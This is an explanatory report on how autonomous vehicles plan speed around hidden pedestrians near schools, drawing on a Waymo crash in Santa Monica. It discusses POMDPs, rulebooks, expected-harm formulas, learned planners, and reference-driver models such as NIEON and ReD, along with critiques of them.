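The guarantee depends on strong assumptions, including that the car detects everything in view and that hidden road users obey traffic rules. The test was also much easier than a school street. With 15 metres of visible road and the simulation's braking, the stopping-distance rule allows about 25 mph, but a child beside the car's path may leave it almost no distance to stop. If the child is 1.5 metres away and can run at 3 m/s, the car can guarantee a stop only at speeds up to about 3.6 mph, however it plans its approach.

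*Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) simulated a pedestrian hidden between two parked cars. Its planner treats hidden areas as risky, so the car tries to avoid them and slows down near them. By the time the pedestrian came into view, 6.5 metres away, the car had cut its speed by 65%. A version that ignored hidden areas was still at its original speed, and it swerved and missed the pedestrian by 30 centimetres.

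That planner assumed that hidden pedestrians move at no more than 0.84 m/s, a slow walk. With the clearance and braking in the table above, that assumption would allow a speed of almost 27 mph. The gap between the parked cars was also marked in advance as a place where pedestrians might appear.

### Planning with probabilities

Reachable sets treat a space as either possibly occupied or empty, so the car slows as much for a hidden child who is very unlikely to be there as for one who probably is. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model that instead uses probabilities to make a series of decisions when part of the situation is hidden. For a car passing a van, the hidden part is whether a child is behind the van and, if so, where the child is and how the child is moving.

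The car keeps a probability for each possibility, known as its belief, and updates it as the sensors report more. The new belief in a situation s′ is proportional to

P(observation | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, action) × belief(s)

where the sum runs over every situation s that could have led to s′. Suppose the car starts with a 1% chance that a stationary child is behind the van, equally likely to be anywhere in the hidden space. If its sensors then clear half of that space and find nobody, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

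The designers also assign a reward to making progress and a penalty to harsh braking or a collision. The planner chooses the action with the best expected total, including the benefit of what the car might see next, so it can creep forward to check a gap if the information is worth the delay. It can drive faster than a planner that prepares for the worst case because it assumes that a child is probably not there and the penalty for hitting one is large but finite. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* points out that such planners can be less conservative than worst-case ones but offer no guarantee of safety.

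An early simulation in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018) showed the value of anticipating hidden people. Another vehicle blocked the car's view of part of a crosswalk. A simple controller slowed down to steer round the vehicle, then sped up and narrowly missed a pedestrian behind it. The POMDP controller adjusted its speed according to its belief about the hidden area. It used a shortcut called QMDP, which assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action. This assumption saves a lot of computing, but it means the controller does not make the car creep forward just to see more.

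The choice of rewards can matter as much as the method. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) combined a POMDP planner with automatic emergency braking and tested it on scenarios from Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme. With some reward values, the car drove conservatively and never needed the emergency brakes. With others, it passed obstacles faster and needed the emergency brakes every time to avoid a collision. A car tuned that way would look a lot like the Waymo on 24th Street. The designers found it hard to choose suitable values.

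Computing the answer is also difficult. *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020) describes POMDPs as very complex to solve in real time, although newer programs can do so by simulating a random sample of possible futures.

Nyberg and colleagues object that sampling possible futures can miss rare events. If the chance of a child behind a van is 1 in 1,000 and the program samples 500 futures, there is a 61% chance that none of them contains a child. The car would then drive as if the space were empty. A program can sample more of the dangerous futures and correct for the oversampling afterwards, but its designers must decide in advance which futures are dangerous.

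*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* continued work on these methods in 2026. Nyberg and colleagues want to add learned probabilities to their planner so that it could consider several likely futures while keeping an emergency stop available.

All of these planners need a starting probability, like the 1% in the van example, and the car can't get it from the shape of the hidden space.

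## Turning several cues into one driving decision

The starting probability has to come from other information about the street, such as the hour, the school on the car's map, the stopped cars and any children in view. The driving policy then has to turn that evidence into one speed. Engineers can set a speed cap for each context, rank the car's objectives by importance, weigh expected harm against delay, or train the car on human driving. A real system may combine several of these.

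### Fixed caps

A fixed cap is a rule such as "at most 15 mph near a school at drop-off". The policy looks up which caps apply and uses the lowest.

After the crash, Debes, a retired accident reconstructionist from Santa Monica, proposed in a letter to a newspaper that Waymo's cars slow to 10 mph whenever they pass stopped cars (*Recent accident just shows that Waymo vehicles drive too aggressively*, 2026). He calculated that the Waymo would barely have stopped in time from 16 mph, which is close to the estimate from Waymo's own published speeds. He argues that, in general, a car should be able to stop within the length of the vehicle it is passing, or about 15 feet. A car that responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes hard can easily do this from 10 mph, but a car with a one-second response time and weaker braking would have to slow to about 8 mph.

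The cap is simple, but "stopped cars" includes the parked cars that line city streets. Driving past them at 10 mph instead of 25 adds 3.6 minutes per mile. Limiting the cap to schools at drop-off removes nearly all of that delay but leaves children elsewhere without its protection.

A cap usually fails because it treats every scene that meets its conditions alike. A limit of 15 mph is needlessly slow when only teachers are in school, and probably too fast when children are weaving between cars. Caps also can't add up evidence from several cues. If a school at drop-off and a visible group of children each have a cap of 15 mph, the car drives at 15 when both are present, although the two together are surely riskier than either alone.

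### Ranked rules

Ranking a car's driving rules lets engineers decide in advance which ones it should break when it can't follow them all. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described such a ranking, which they call a rulebook, for the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy. Each rule scores an outcome by how badly it violates a requirement, with zero meaning full compliance. If the ranking is complete, the planner compares two paths on the most important rule where their scores differ and chooses the one with the lower score. A rule against collisions ranks above a rule against crossing a solid line, so the car may cross the line to avoid a crash.

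In one experiment, the car had to pass a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked above lane-keeping, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave more room. With the order reversed, it stayed in its lane and passed closer, which would be more dangerous for a child stepping out from behind the vehicle.

How a rule scores violations matters as much as the order of the rules. For a speed limit, Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time the car spends above it, so that a car that has to break the limit does so briefly. Suppose an engineer applied this to a 10 mph cap along the 90 feet of queue on 24th Street, and the car detected the queue too late to slow to 10. It would be over the cap for 3.6 seconds at 17 mph and 5.1 seconds at 12 mph, so 17 mph would count as the smaller violation. The paper also gives a version that multiplies the time by the excess speed. This scores 17 mph at about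 25 and 12 mph at about 10, making 12 mph the smaller violation.

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) found the same sensitivity in a larger rulebook. Their 19 rules could be ranked in more than 10³⁵ ways, so they sorted the rules into groups and ranked the groups. They then compared the rulebook's choices with people's preferences between possible paths in 92 driving scenes. The rulebook agreed with the majority 80.9% of the time, nearly as often as a typical individual did (about 84%). Changing one rule, so that only the centre of the car had to be on the correct side of the road, reversed 69 of the rulebook's choices.

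When Chang and colleagues let the order of the groups vary from scene to scene, agreement rose to about 86%. They seem to have fitted and scored each order on the same preferences, so part of the gain may not carry over to new scenes. In one scene, where several pedestrians came very close to the car, the standard order made the car dodge them, but most people wanted it to stay on course. None of the 19 rules mentions a school or a blocked view, so the test doesn't measure how well a rulebook handles either.

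Ranking has a more basic problem with caution. If pedestrian safety always comes before progress, no time saving can justify even a tiny increase in risk. Driving slower past a row of parked vans is nearly always a little safer, so a strict ranking would make the car crawl. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) avoids this by adding a threshold. The designer sets an acceptable level of risk, and the rule treats every path below it as equally good. Lower-ranked rules such as progress then choose among those paths, so the car drives about as fast as the threshold allows. By setting the threshold, the designer also decides, without stating it, how much risk to accept to save a minute of travel.

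Adding a rule later is also hard. Censi and colleagues show that a new rule is guaranteed to preserve existing preferences only if it is ranked last. A rule about slowing down near schools would do almost nothing there, because it would only break ties between paths that were equal on every other rule, including progress. The engineer has to insert it higher up and then check what else has changed. NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in 2019, and the company estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

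### Expected harm plus delay

A planner that minimises expected harm plus delay needs the exchange rate in writing. The following formula is purely illustrative. Let the cost of driving one metre at speed v be

C(v) = T/v + λKv³

At speed v, the car takes 1/v seconds to cover a metre, and T is the value of one second. λ is the chance, per metre, that somebody steps out in front of the car. Kv³ is the expected harm if somebody does, and K sets its scale. The energy of an impact grows as v², and the extra factor of v roughly accounts for a faster car being less likely to stop in time.

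Going faster lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest where the two effects balance:

−T/v² + 3λKv² = 0, so v = (T/(3λK))^(1/4)

The best speed therefore varies as λ^(−1/4). Suppose 25 mph is right for an ordinary street. If λ is 16 times higher outside a school, the best speed there is half that, or 12.5 mph.

If harm grows as v² instead, the best speed varies as λ^(−1/3), and the same 16-fold rise gives about 9.9 mph. The steeper harm curve gives the higher speed because both versions start from 25 mph, and where harm is steep, a small reduction in speed removes a lot of it.

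| Rise in λ | Best speed if harm grows as v² | Best speed if harm grows as v³ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 mph | 25 mph |
| 4-fold | 15.7 mph | 17.7 mph |
| 8-fold | 12.5 mph | 14.9 mph |
| 16-fold | 9.9 mph | 12.5 mph |
| 64-fold | 6.3 mph | 8.8 mph |

The right exponent depends partly on what counts as harm. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's injury curves, which leave out children, the chance of serious injury grows a little faster than the square of the impact speed between 15 and 25 mph. The chance of death grows roughly as the fifth power between 20 and 30 mph. With that exponent, a 16-fold rise in λ would slow the car only to about 16 mph. An engineer who counts only deaths would therefore choose a higher speed than one who counts serious injuries.

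The value of time is also a judgement. The Waymo on 24th Street had just let its passenger out, so driving very slowly would not have delayed anyone on board. The company would still have lost some earnings and the next customer would have waited longer, but if those losses came to a sixteenth of the usual T, the best speed would halve. Traffic behind the car raises T. With one passenger and three delayed drivers, T is four times as large as with the passenger alone, and the best speed is 41% higher.

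The formula also assumes that λ doesn't depend on how the car behaves. Wongpiromsarn gives a counterexample in which a car travelling at 15 m/s (about 34 mph) approaches people on the pavement 25 metres ahead. If the car slows, some of them will take it as a sign that they can cross. The example uses invented probabilities for this and measures harm by the square of the impact speed.

| What the car does | Chance that somebody steps out | Squared impact speed if they do | Expected harm |
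|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slows gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brakes to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps its speed and moves over by 1 metre | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

In this example, gentle slowing makes the expected harm almost eight times as high, because it makes people ten times as likely to step out and hardly reduces the impact speed. The example exaggerates the effect because the car never brakes harder once somebody is in the road. A real car would brake harder, and its lower speed would give it a better chance of stopping. But some people do step out because a car is slowing, and a planner that assumes pedestrians don't react to the car will fail to account for them.

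### Counting the same evidence twice

To use the formula on 24th Street, the car needs a value of λ for the whole scene. Suppose school hours, stopped cars and visible children each multiply λ by 4 when they occur alone. If the three cues are independent, together they multiply λ by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and the best speed with v³ falls to 8.8 mph.

But all three may be signs of one thing, a drop-off. Suppose a street is eight times as dangerous as usual during a drop-off and no more dangerous than usual otherwise, and that any one of the cues makes a drop-off 43% likely. One cue then raises λ by

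0.43 × 8 + 0.57 × 1 ≈ 4

Two or three cues together make a drop-off almost certain, but they can't raise λ above 8, the value for a drop-off. The best speed is then 14.9 mph. A planner that multiplied the cues together would count the same drop-off three times and drive 6 mph slower than necessary.

Cues can also reinforce each other. A tall stopped vehicle adds little danger on a street with no pedestrians but a lot where children are getting out of cars, so the two cues together may add more danger than their separate effects suggest. A fixed multiplier for each cue can't represent either kind of dependence. The engineer needs a value for each combination of cues, and the number of combinations grows as quickly as it does in an ODD.

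In this formula, driving too fast raises the total cost more than driving too slowly. If the true rise is 8-fold and the car drives at 8.8 mph, the cost is 31% above the minimum. If the true rise is 64-fold and the car drives at 14.9 mph, the cost is 64% above the minimum. A planner that assigns the two rises equal probability should use their average, 36-fold, which gives 10.2 mph. That is slower than the midpoint between the two speeds, so under this formula uncertainty is a reason for some extra caution.

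By the same formula, the Waymo's speed of 17 mph would be best on a street 4.7 times as risky as usual, which is slightly riskier than one cue alone would make it. This doesn't show whether 17 mph was the right speed, because every multiplier here is made up.

### Why nobody has the real numbers

Real multipliers would have to come from data, and the relevant events are rare. For *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's researchers searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for unusual and difficult scenes. Software picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 2,000 miles. Encounters with pedestrians are only one of the eleven kinds of scene in those miles, and most of these encounters presumably ended without harm.

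Collisions with children are rarer still. If a fleet passed three million drop-offs without hitting anyone, the true rate could still be as high as one child hit per million drop-offs, at 95% confidence. Engineers can learn faster by counting how often somebody steps out, whether or not the car hits them. These counts help estimate λ but not K, the scale of the harm.

Thresholds bring another difficulty, because a small change in one can abruptly change what the car does. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car on the same street keeps its speed if the designer accepts a collision probability of 0.1%, but comes to a complete stop or moves over if the designer accepts anything less. The expected-harm formula changes speed more smoothly, but its cues can still switch on and off. In the three-cue example, a car that treats the cues as independent would alternate between 12.5 and 8.8 mph if its detector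 kept losing and finding the only visible child. A planner can smooth this out by letting a cue fade over several seconds, but some false alarms would then last longer.

A formula gives an unlisted cue a multiplier of 1, so the cue has no effect on the decision. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its cars' software in November 2026 because of trouble with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where a person directs the traffic. Another Waymo had tried to drive past a rolling roadblock, in which police slow the traffic behind them. None of these situations is very unusual. Public accounts don't show whether the cars failed to recognise the situations or recognised them and had no suitable response, and the two faults need different repairs.

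### Learning from human driving

Engineers can avoid writing down λ, K or T by training a neural network on many recorded human drives to predict the path the driver took next. An "end-to-end" planner goes directly from camera images to a path, without a separate stage in which engineers define a queue or a crossing guard. If the recorded drivers slowed down outside schools, the network may learn to do the same, perhaps from cues that nobody thought to list.

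A network trained to imitate human drivers can learn their bad habits too, and many people drive too fast past schools. It can also learn to rely on the car's own recent speed as a shortcut. Speed over the last second or two predicts speed over the next few seconds very well, so the network can imitate most driving well while making little use of what is on the road.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found this shortcut in Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA planner that generates its reasoning as text before it produces a path. In simulation, they put a stationary obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead, and paired each scene with an identical one without the obstacle. They found that 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the space the obstacle occupied. The figure was 65% at locations they had held back for a second test.

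Those figures come from single plans, so Cercola and colleagues also let the planner drive and replan as the car approached. In 24 reconstructed street scenes, adding a stopped vehicle raised the rate of frontal collisions from about one in four to about four in five. The high rate without the vehicle suggests that the simulation was difficult for the planner in other ways. In a stricter test, they made a vehicle already in the scene stop. In 24 scenes where the car had to brake to avoid that vehicle, it slowed by about 2 m/s but still hit the vehicle in 13.

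The planner had the information to detect an obstacle, since a simple program could tell almost perfectly from the network's internal image data whether one was there. But when Cercola and colleagues removed the record of the car's recent motion, the planned distance changed about ten times as much as when they blanked the cameras. The written reasoning had even less influence. Turning a stopped vehicle sideways raised the share of explanations that called for a stop from 10.4% to 99%, but changed the planned distance by only 41 centimetres.

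An ordinary test on recorded drives would have missed the problem. In recordings with a stationary object near the car's path, only 2.5% of the plans hit the object. Most of these objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, which the car didn't need to brake for. The recordings contain few cases where the car must brake hard for something standing in its lane, because human drivers rarely get into that position.

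These tests used visible obstacles. Contextual caution is harder because the planner has to slow down for a child it can't see, based on cues such as a crossing guard or a line of cars. If a visible vehicle in the lane has so little effect on the planned speed, weaker roadside cues probably have even less, though the experiment didn't test them.

Cercola and colleagues then improved the behaviour without retraining the network. They added a penalty that pushed the path away from the obstacle while the planner was producing it. When they supplied the obstacle's exact position, the share of plans that hit it fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and there were no collisions in the 24 scenes that required braking. When they estimated the position from the network's own image data, the share at the new places still fell from 65% to 11.7%. In effect, they added a hand-written harm term to a learned planner.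 That term needs a position, and a hidden child's position is unknown, so an engineer would have to supply a guess about where a child might be.

Researchers also test such planners on the difficult scenes that Xu and colleagues collected. Experts rated three possible paths in each scene from 0 to 10, and a planner scores well if its path is close to one they liked. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists the ten best published results on the part of the data that Waymo keeps hidden, including 7.84 for the planner SimWAM and 7.856 for FROST-Drive. A gap that small means very little for a school street. The score averages all eleven kinds of scene, so good marks at roadworks can offset poor ones near pedestrians. It also judges one plan at a time, so the planner never has to deal with the results of following its plan.

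### What too much caution costs

With all four methods, the easiest way to look safe near schools is to slow down everywhere. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes a San Francisco passenger whose Waymo once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while somebody unloaded furniture. A reader quoted in Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) complained of Waymos that freeze at minor obstacles and cause traffic jams. These are anecdotes, but a car that stops on a narrow street does block everybody behind it. Outside a school, those drivers are mostly parents with children in the car, and some of these families may decide to get out and walk.

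Sudden slowing also raises the risk of a rear-end collision. Suppose a taxi slows from 25 to 12.5 mph and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the taxi brakes at 4 m/s², the gap between the cars shrinks by about 4.5 metres in that time. If it brakes at 1 m/s², the gap shrinks by 1.1 metres, but the taxi has to begin slowing about 47 metres before the hazard. It can start that early if it relies on a map and a clock, but not if it waits for a detector that fires beside the queue.

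Unpredictable stops also confuse pedestrians. Someone waiting to cross has to guess whether a slowing taxi is giving way or reacting to something else, and a child may guess wrong. A steady, slightly lower speed along the whole street is easier to interpret than braking at each parked van.

During training, developers can limit how much progress a planner loses to caution. When Luo and colleagues retrained their planners on scenes with a hidden pedestrian, they accepted a new version only if it kept at least 90% of its earlier progress in matching scenes without one. They would have rejected a version that avoided every collision but made only 85% of its earlier progress in those matching scenes.

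### Did Waymo make its cars more assertive?

Several reports say that Waymo made its cars less cautious in the year before the Santa Monica crash, and the company has confirmed part of this. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (June 2025) relayed a San Francisco Chronicle report that the cars had begun rolling forward at crosswalks before pedestrians had finished crossing. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, said that assertive drivers are more predictable to other people. He also said the change had made the cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data behind that claim.

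Bindley's article appeared in the Wall Street Journal in December 2025, seven weeks before the crash. Another Waymo manager, Chris Ludwick, told her that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. For example, he said, a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get round it, as a human driver would.

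Evidence for the other behaviour in these reports comes from witnesses. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn, and people described cars that changed lanes without signalling or rolled through stop signs. Ludwick wouldn't comment on specific incidents, and Waymo says its cars are designed to come to a full stop. In WRVO's interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley said the company was clear that it had not set out to make the cars bend rules.

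Waymo deliberately made its cars more assertive, but nobody has shown that this affected the speed on 24th Street. None of the confirmed changes concerns schools or passing a queue in the opposite lane. One regular passenger told Bindley that Waymos now pass closer to other cars than a human driver would. This is one person's impression, but if it is generally true, the cars have less time to react to hidden pedestrians.

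Waymo's safety record doesn't settle the question either. The company told Bindley that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers, but that figure covers its whole record and doesn't separate driving before the change from driving after it. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions the more aggressive driving alongside the state's freeway ban of November 2026, but offers no evidence that one led to the other. The state said it imposed the ban because the cars had repeatedly driven into restricted areas.

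Margines and Ludwick are probably right that a timid car causes problems. Their argument is about how the cars behave on average, though, and a fleet can be bolder at four-way stops while also being slower outside schools. A single assertiveness setting for the whole city would be wrong, because avoiding delay justifies boldness on a busy downtown street but matters very little on one school block at half past eight in the morning.

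### What a written rule still offers

Contextual caution is subtle, but the best reason to write it down as rules rather than leave it to a trained network is that people can inspect a bad rule and correct it. The score that counted only the time above the cap rated 17 mph better than 12 mph. Anybody with a calculator can find that mistake and fix it by multiplying the time by the excess speed. To find the comparable fault in Alpamayo-1.5, Cercola and colleagues had to build matched simulations and examine the network's internal data. Reading its explanations would have misled them, because it often produced text saying the car should stop and then a plan to drive on.

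Outsiders can also challenge a written rule, which they can't do with the weights of a network. Censi and colleagues think that national or international regulation should set the ranking of safety and liability rules after public debate, rather than leaving it to engineers alone. A regulator could publish a cap or a value for λ outside schools, and parents and taxi companies could say why they thought it was wrong.

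This advantage is smaller for a large rulebook than for a single cap. An inspector may understand each of 200 rules and still be unable to predict their combined effect. A visible rule can also stay wrong for years if nobody checks it against what happens on the street.

The methods work better together. A developer could let a learned planner choose the speed but cap it at, say, 15 mph on every street within 500 feet of a school during the drop-off window. The planner could slow the car further for cues that nobody had listed, and if it missed them all, the car would still go no faster than 15 mph. The cap would have reduced the Waymo's speed on 24th Street by 2 mph.

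## Judging whether the car was cautious enough

Judging whether 17 mph was too fast requires something to compare it with. Waymo used an attentive human driver, and estimated that such a driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, while its car hit her at under 6 mph. That comparison covers only what happened after she came into view.

### What the 14 mph figure measures

The figure comes from a reference driver, a computer model of a competent human that a developer puts in the same situation as its ADS. Waymo attributes the figure to "our peer-reviewed model" without naming it. The company has described two models that could be the source, NIEON and ReD. A journal accepted the ReD paper only on 6 May 2026, more than three months after the crash, so the figure probably came from NIEON.

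NIEON stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". A conflict is a situation in which two road users will collide unless one of them changes speed or path. The core of the model is a formula for response time, which Waymo's researchers fitted to real drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

Ramp-up time is roughly how long the danger takes to become obvious. It is short when a child runs out from behind an SUV and longer when a car drifts slowly out of its lane. A lower intercept makes the simulated driver react sooner, so the test is harder to pass.

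According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Waymo compares the ADS with NIEON on collisions and on collisions that cause injury. Waymo calls these tests "responder-only" because another road user creates the conflict and the ADS only has to respond.

The gap between 14 and 6 mph comes from a small difference in when braking starts. Suppose both drivers start at 17 mph, brake at 8 m/s² and reach the girl at the same point. Slowing to 6 mph takes about 3.2 metres of braking, and slowing to 14 mph takes about 1.2 metres. The human therefore starts braking 2 metres later, which at 17 mph is 0.26 seconds.

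A human driver could make up for that delay by approaching more slowly. In the table, the girl's position stays fixed, and the human brakes 0.26 seconds after passing the point where the Waymo began to brake.

| Human's approach speed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 17 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | 10.6 mph |
| 13 mph | 6.2 mph |
| 12 mph | 2 mph |
| 11 mph | No impact |

On these assumptions, a human driver who approached at 13 mph would have done about as well as the Waymo did from 17 mph, so approaching 4 mph more slowly would have offset the ADS's entire advantage in reaction time. The table is only a rough guide, because a slower driver would also have encountered the girl at a different moment.

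### How ReD works

ReD, short for Reference Driver, simulates more of the driver's behaviour. Researchers at Waymo and Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) published the model in *Nature Communications* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*). They based it on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a creature acts to keep its observations close to what it expects and prefers. Every 0.2 seconds the simulated driver goes through these steps:

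1. **Look.** The driver perceives how large the other vehicle appears and how fast that apparent size is growing. Very slow growth is imperceptible, so the driver may not notice at once that a distant car is braking.
2. **Predict.** The driver holds 75 guesses about what the other vehicle is doing and projects each one six seconds ahead. The guesses favour lawful behaviour until the other vehicle visibly breaks a rule.
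3. **Add up surprise.** The driver scores the current plan on keeping its preferred speed, staying in lane, avoiding harsh braking or steering, avoiding collisions and keeping a safe margin. Surprise is the gap between the best possible score and the score the driver now expects.
4. **Keep the plan or replace it.** If enough surprise has built up, the driver samples 100 new plans, concentrates on the best tenth, and repeats this ten times. Otherwise the driver extends the old plan by one step.

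The running total of surprise is

E(t) = E(t−1) + λ·ε(t)

where ε is the surprise at that step and λ sets how quickly it accumulates. The driver makes a new plan when E reaches 1. Small worries can therefore build up over several seconds, while an obvious emergency triggers a new plan much sooner.

In one simulated run, the car ahead braked hard while both cars were travelling at 15 m/s, 1.5 seconds apart. The driver took 0.6 seconds to notice and another 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise to respond. Moving a foot from one pedal to the other added 0.2 seconds, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds.

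Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in three kinds of conflict.

| Conflict | Human data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes hard | Pooled studies of response times, and recordings of real driving in the United States and Africa | The model responded later when the gap was longer and braked harder when the danger was more urgent, as people do |
| An oncoming car cuts across the lane | 21 or 22 people for each of three angles, in a simulator in Leeds | At the middle angle the model crashed in 82.3% of runs, and most people crashed too |
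| A car turns right into the lane without yielding | 26 people for each of two versions, in a simulator in Guelph, Canada | Typical response times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of people's |

The right-turn result is the most persuasive because the researchers tuned 13 settings by hand to fit the other two conflicts, then left them unchanged for the right turn. However, the human samples are small, and Waymo has an interest in the outcome. Four of the seven researchers worked there, and the company paid TU Delft for part of the research, according to the preprint, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025).

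Crashing as often as people do is a success for a model of human behaviour, but it seems inconsistent with Waymo's description of ReD as a benchmark for a "careful, competent human driver". Schumann and colleagues fitted the model to ordinary drivers and to simulator volunteers who had not been selected for careful driving.

The model assumes that other drivers obey the rules, a human weakness that matters a lot outside a school. When the researchers removed this assumption, the simulated driver reacted earlier to the turning car and avoided nearly every crash. They kept it because people make it too, and because without it the driver was unrealistically timid in normal traffic. The dispute over 24th Street is about how far a driver should rely on the same assumption when children are getting out of cars.

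### Whether ReD slows down before there is a conflict

Waymo says ReD can model "proactive avoidance", in which a driver anticipates a risk and never gets into the conflict. If it can, the company could use the model to answer the criticism that its tests begin too late, but the published comparison with people doesn't show that ReD can do this.

None of the three conflicts includes a pedestrian or a blocked view. The simulated driver's preferred speed is the speed at which the scene starts. If a tester started ReD at the ADS's approach speed of 17 mph, the model would use 17 mph as the preferred speed and penalize anything slower. The comparison would then show which driver responds better from 17 mph. A tester could enter a lower preferred speed, but someone would have to choose it.

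Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that the model needs further work on road users hidden behind objects, and that it lacks the perceptual measures for something moving across the driver's path, such as a pedestrian stepping into the street.

Waymo's claim has some basis. ReD builds on an earlier model of routine driving that dealt with blocked views, and it kept the part that makes the modelled driver value information, which could lead the driver to slow down or move over for a better view. That part changed the driver's behaviour substantially in extra simulations with limited visibility, but it made almost no difference in the conflicts with human data, because the driver could do little to learn more. The modelled driver also tries to keep enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. An engineer might extend that margin to cover a child who could be behind an SUV, but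 would first need data on the way careful drivers pass an SUV.

### Koopman's objection

Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, published a criticism of Waymo's claim about a week after the crash. The argument of Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, runs roughly as follows:

1. The right comparison is with a careful and competent driver, who adjusts to the risks apparent in a scene before a collision is imminent.
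2. The risks on 24th Street were apparent, since it was drop-off time at a school, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.
3. A careful and competent driver would therefore have taken extra care before the girl appeared.
4. A model like NIEON measures only the response after she appeared.
5. Doing better than that model therefore can't show that the car was careful enough or that the crash was unavoidable.

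He illustrates this with a crash six days earlier. On 17 January 2026, a robotaxi run by Amazon's Zoox hit the opening door of a parked car and may have hurt the driver's hand. Zoox said the driver opened the door suddenly and contact was unavoidable. Koopman replies that a careful driver might have seen somebody finish parking in a busy shopping street, or noticed a person sitting in the car, and slowed down or moved left. He admits he doesn't know whether any such signs were visible, because Zoox hasn't released its video.

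The Zoox case is useful because it involves neither a child nor a school. Reacting quickly to an opening door is valuable, but a car that leaves an extra metre of space when it passes may not need to.

Waymo's term "responder-only" supports Koopman's account of what such tests measure. His choice of comparison is a value judgement, but Waymo can hardly object to it because it described ReD in nearly the same words. These two points are enough to show that the 14 mph figure does not assess the approach speed.

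Koopman needs a stronger argument to show that the Waymo was careless. His description relies partly on the double-parked vehicles in NHTSA's account, which are absent from the NTSB's, though the school and the time of day still support it without them. He also doesn't say what speed a careful driver would have chosen. The car was already travelling 8 mph below the limit, which someone could consider the extra care he wanted.

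In a footnote, Koopman says nobody outside Waymo knows whether the car had adapted to the scene, but that the company has presumably told its most favourable story and deserves no credit for anything it hasn't claimed. That is a sensible way to read a press statement, but Waymo's silence is weak evidence of how the car behaved, since a company facing two federal investigations may have legal reasons to say little.

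He still sees some use for reference drivers. In his book on the safety of AI in physical machines, he says conflict-based models are useful but not enough to decide whether a driver was negligent.

### Waymo's best reply, and how fast people drive near schools

Waymo could reply that "careful and competent" describes a driver nobody has measured. NIEON can be wrong, but its response times come from data, and the company can set them before a test. A critic who says after a crash that the car should have gone slower can always find a speed that would have prevented it, which on 24th Street is about 16 mph.

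The company says it combines acceptance criteria from several methods, so a separate criterion may cover approach speed. But it hasn't published a result for driving past a school at drop-off.

Waymo's most practical argument would be that people drive past schools faster than its cars do. The University of San Francisco academic's remark to KQED about speeding in school zones supports this, but it came with no measurements. Caltrans's figures on speeding cover urban and suburban roads in general, so they may not reflect driving near schools, since a driver who speeds on a wide road at noon may still drive slowly past a line of parents' cars.

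None of the public accounts of the crash includes the speeds of human drivers on 24th Street at drop-off. A city could collect them cheaply with a radar unit over a few school weeks. It would need to separate mornings with a queue from mornings without one, and leave out drivers stuck behind another car, because the car in front limits their speed.

The results would still need interpreting. If most people passed the queue at 22 mph, the Waymo would have been more cautious than a typical driver, but typical drivers may not be careful. A regulator could instead use the slowest quarter of drivers as its benchmark for care, and if they drove at 12 mph, the Waymo's 17 mph would look fast. Waymo and Koopman may have different drivers in mind, and a survey would at least show how much those drivers' speeds differ.

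### What the official standards require

NHTSA's phrase "appropriate caution" clearly covers the approach, but the agency hasn't specified a speed. It is investigating to find safety defects, so one car's careless pass matters mainly as a sign of how the whole fleet drives. A preliminary evaluation is an early stage, after which NHTSA can close the case or begin a fuller engineering analysis, which may lead to a recall.

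The NTSB is trying to establish the probable cause of this crash and intends to issue recommendations to prevent similar ones. It cannot order a recall, and it doesn't decide who is legally at fault. It could name the car's speed as a cause, or the way the school runs its drop-off, or both. If it left speed out, that wouldn't prove the speed was prudent, because a car can drive too fast past a school without its speed causing the crash.

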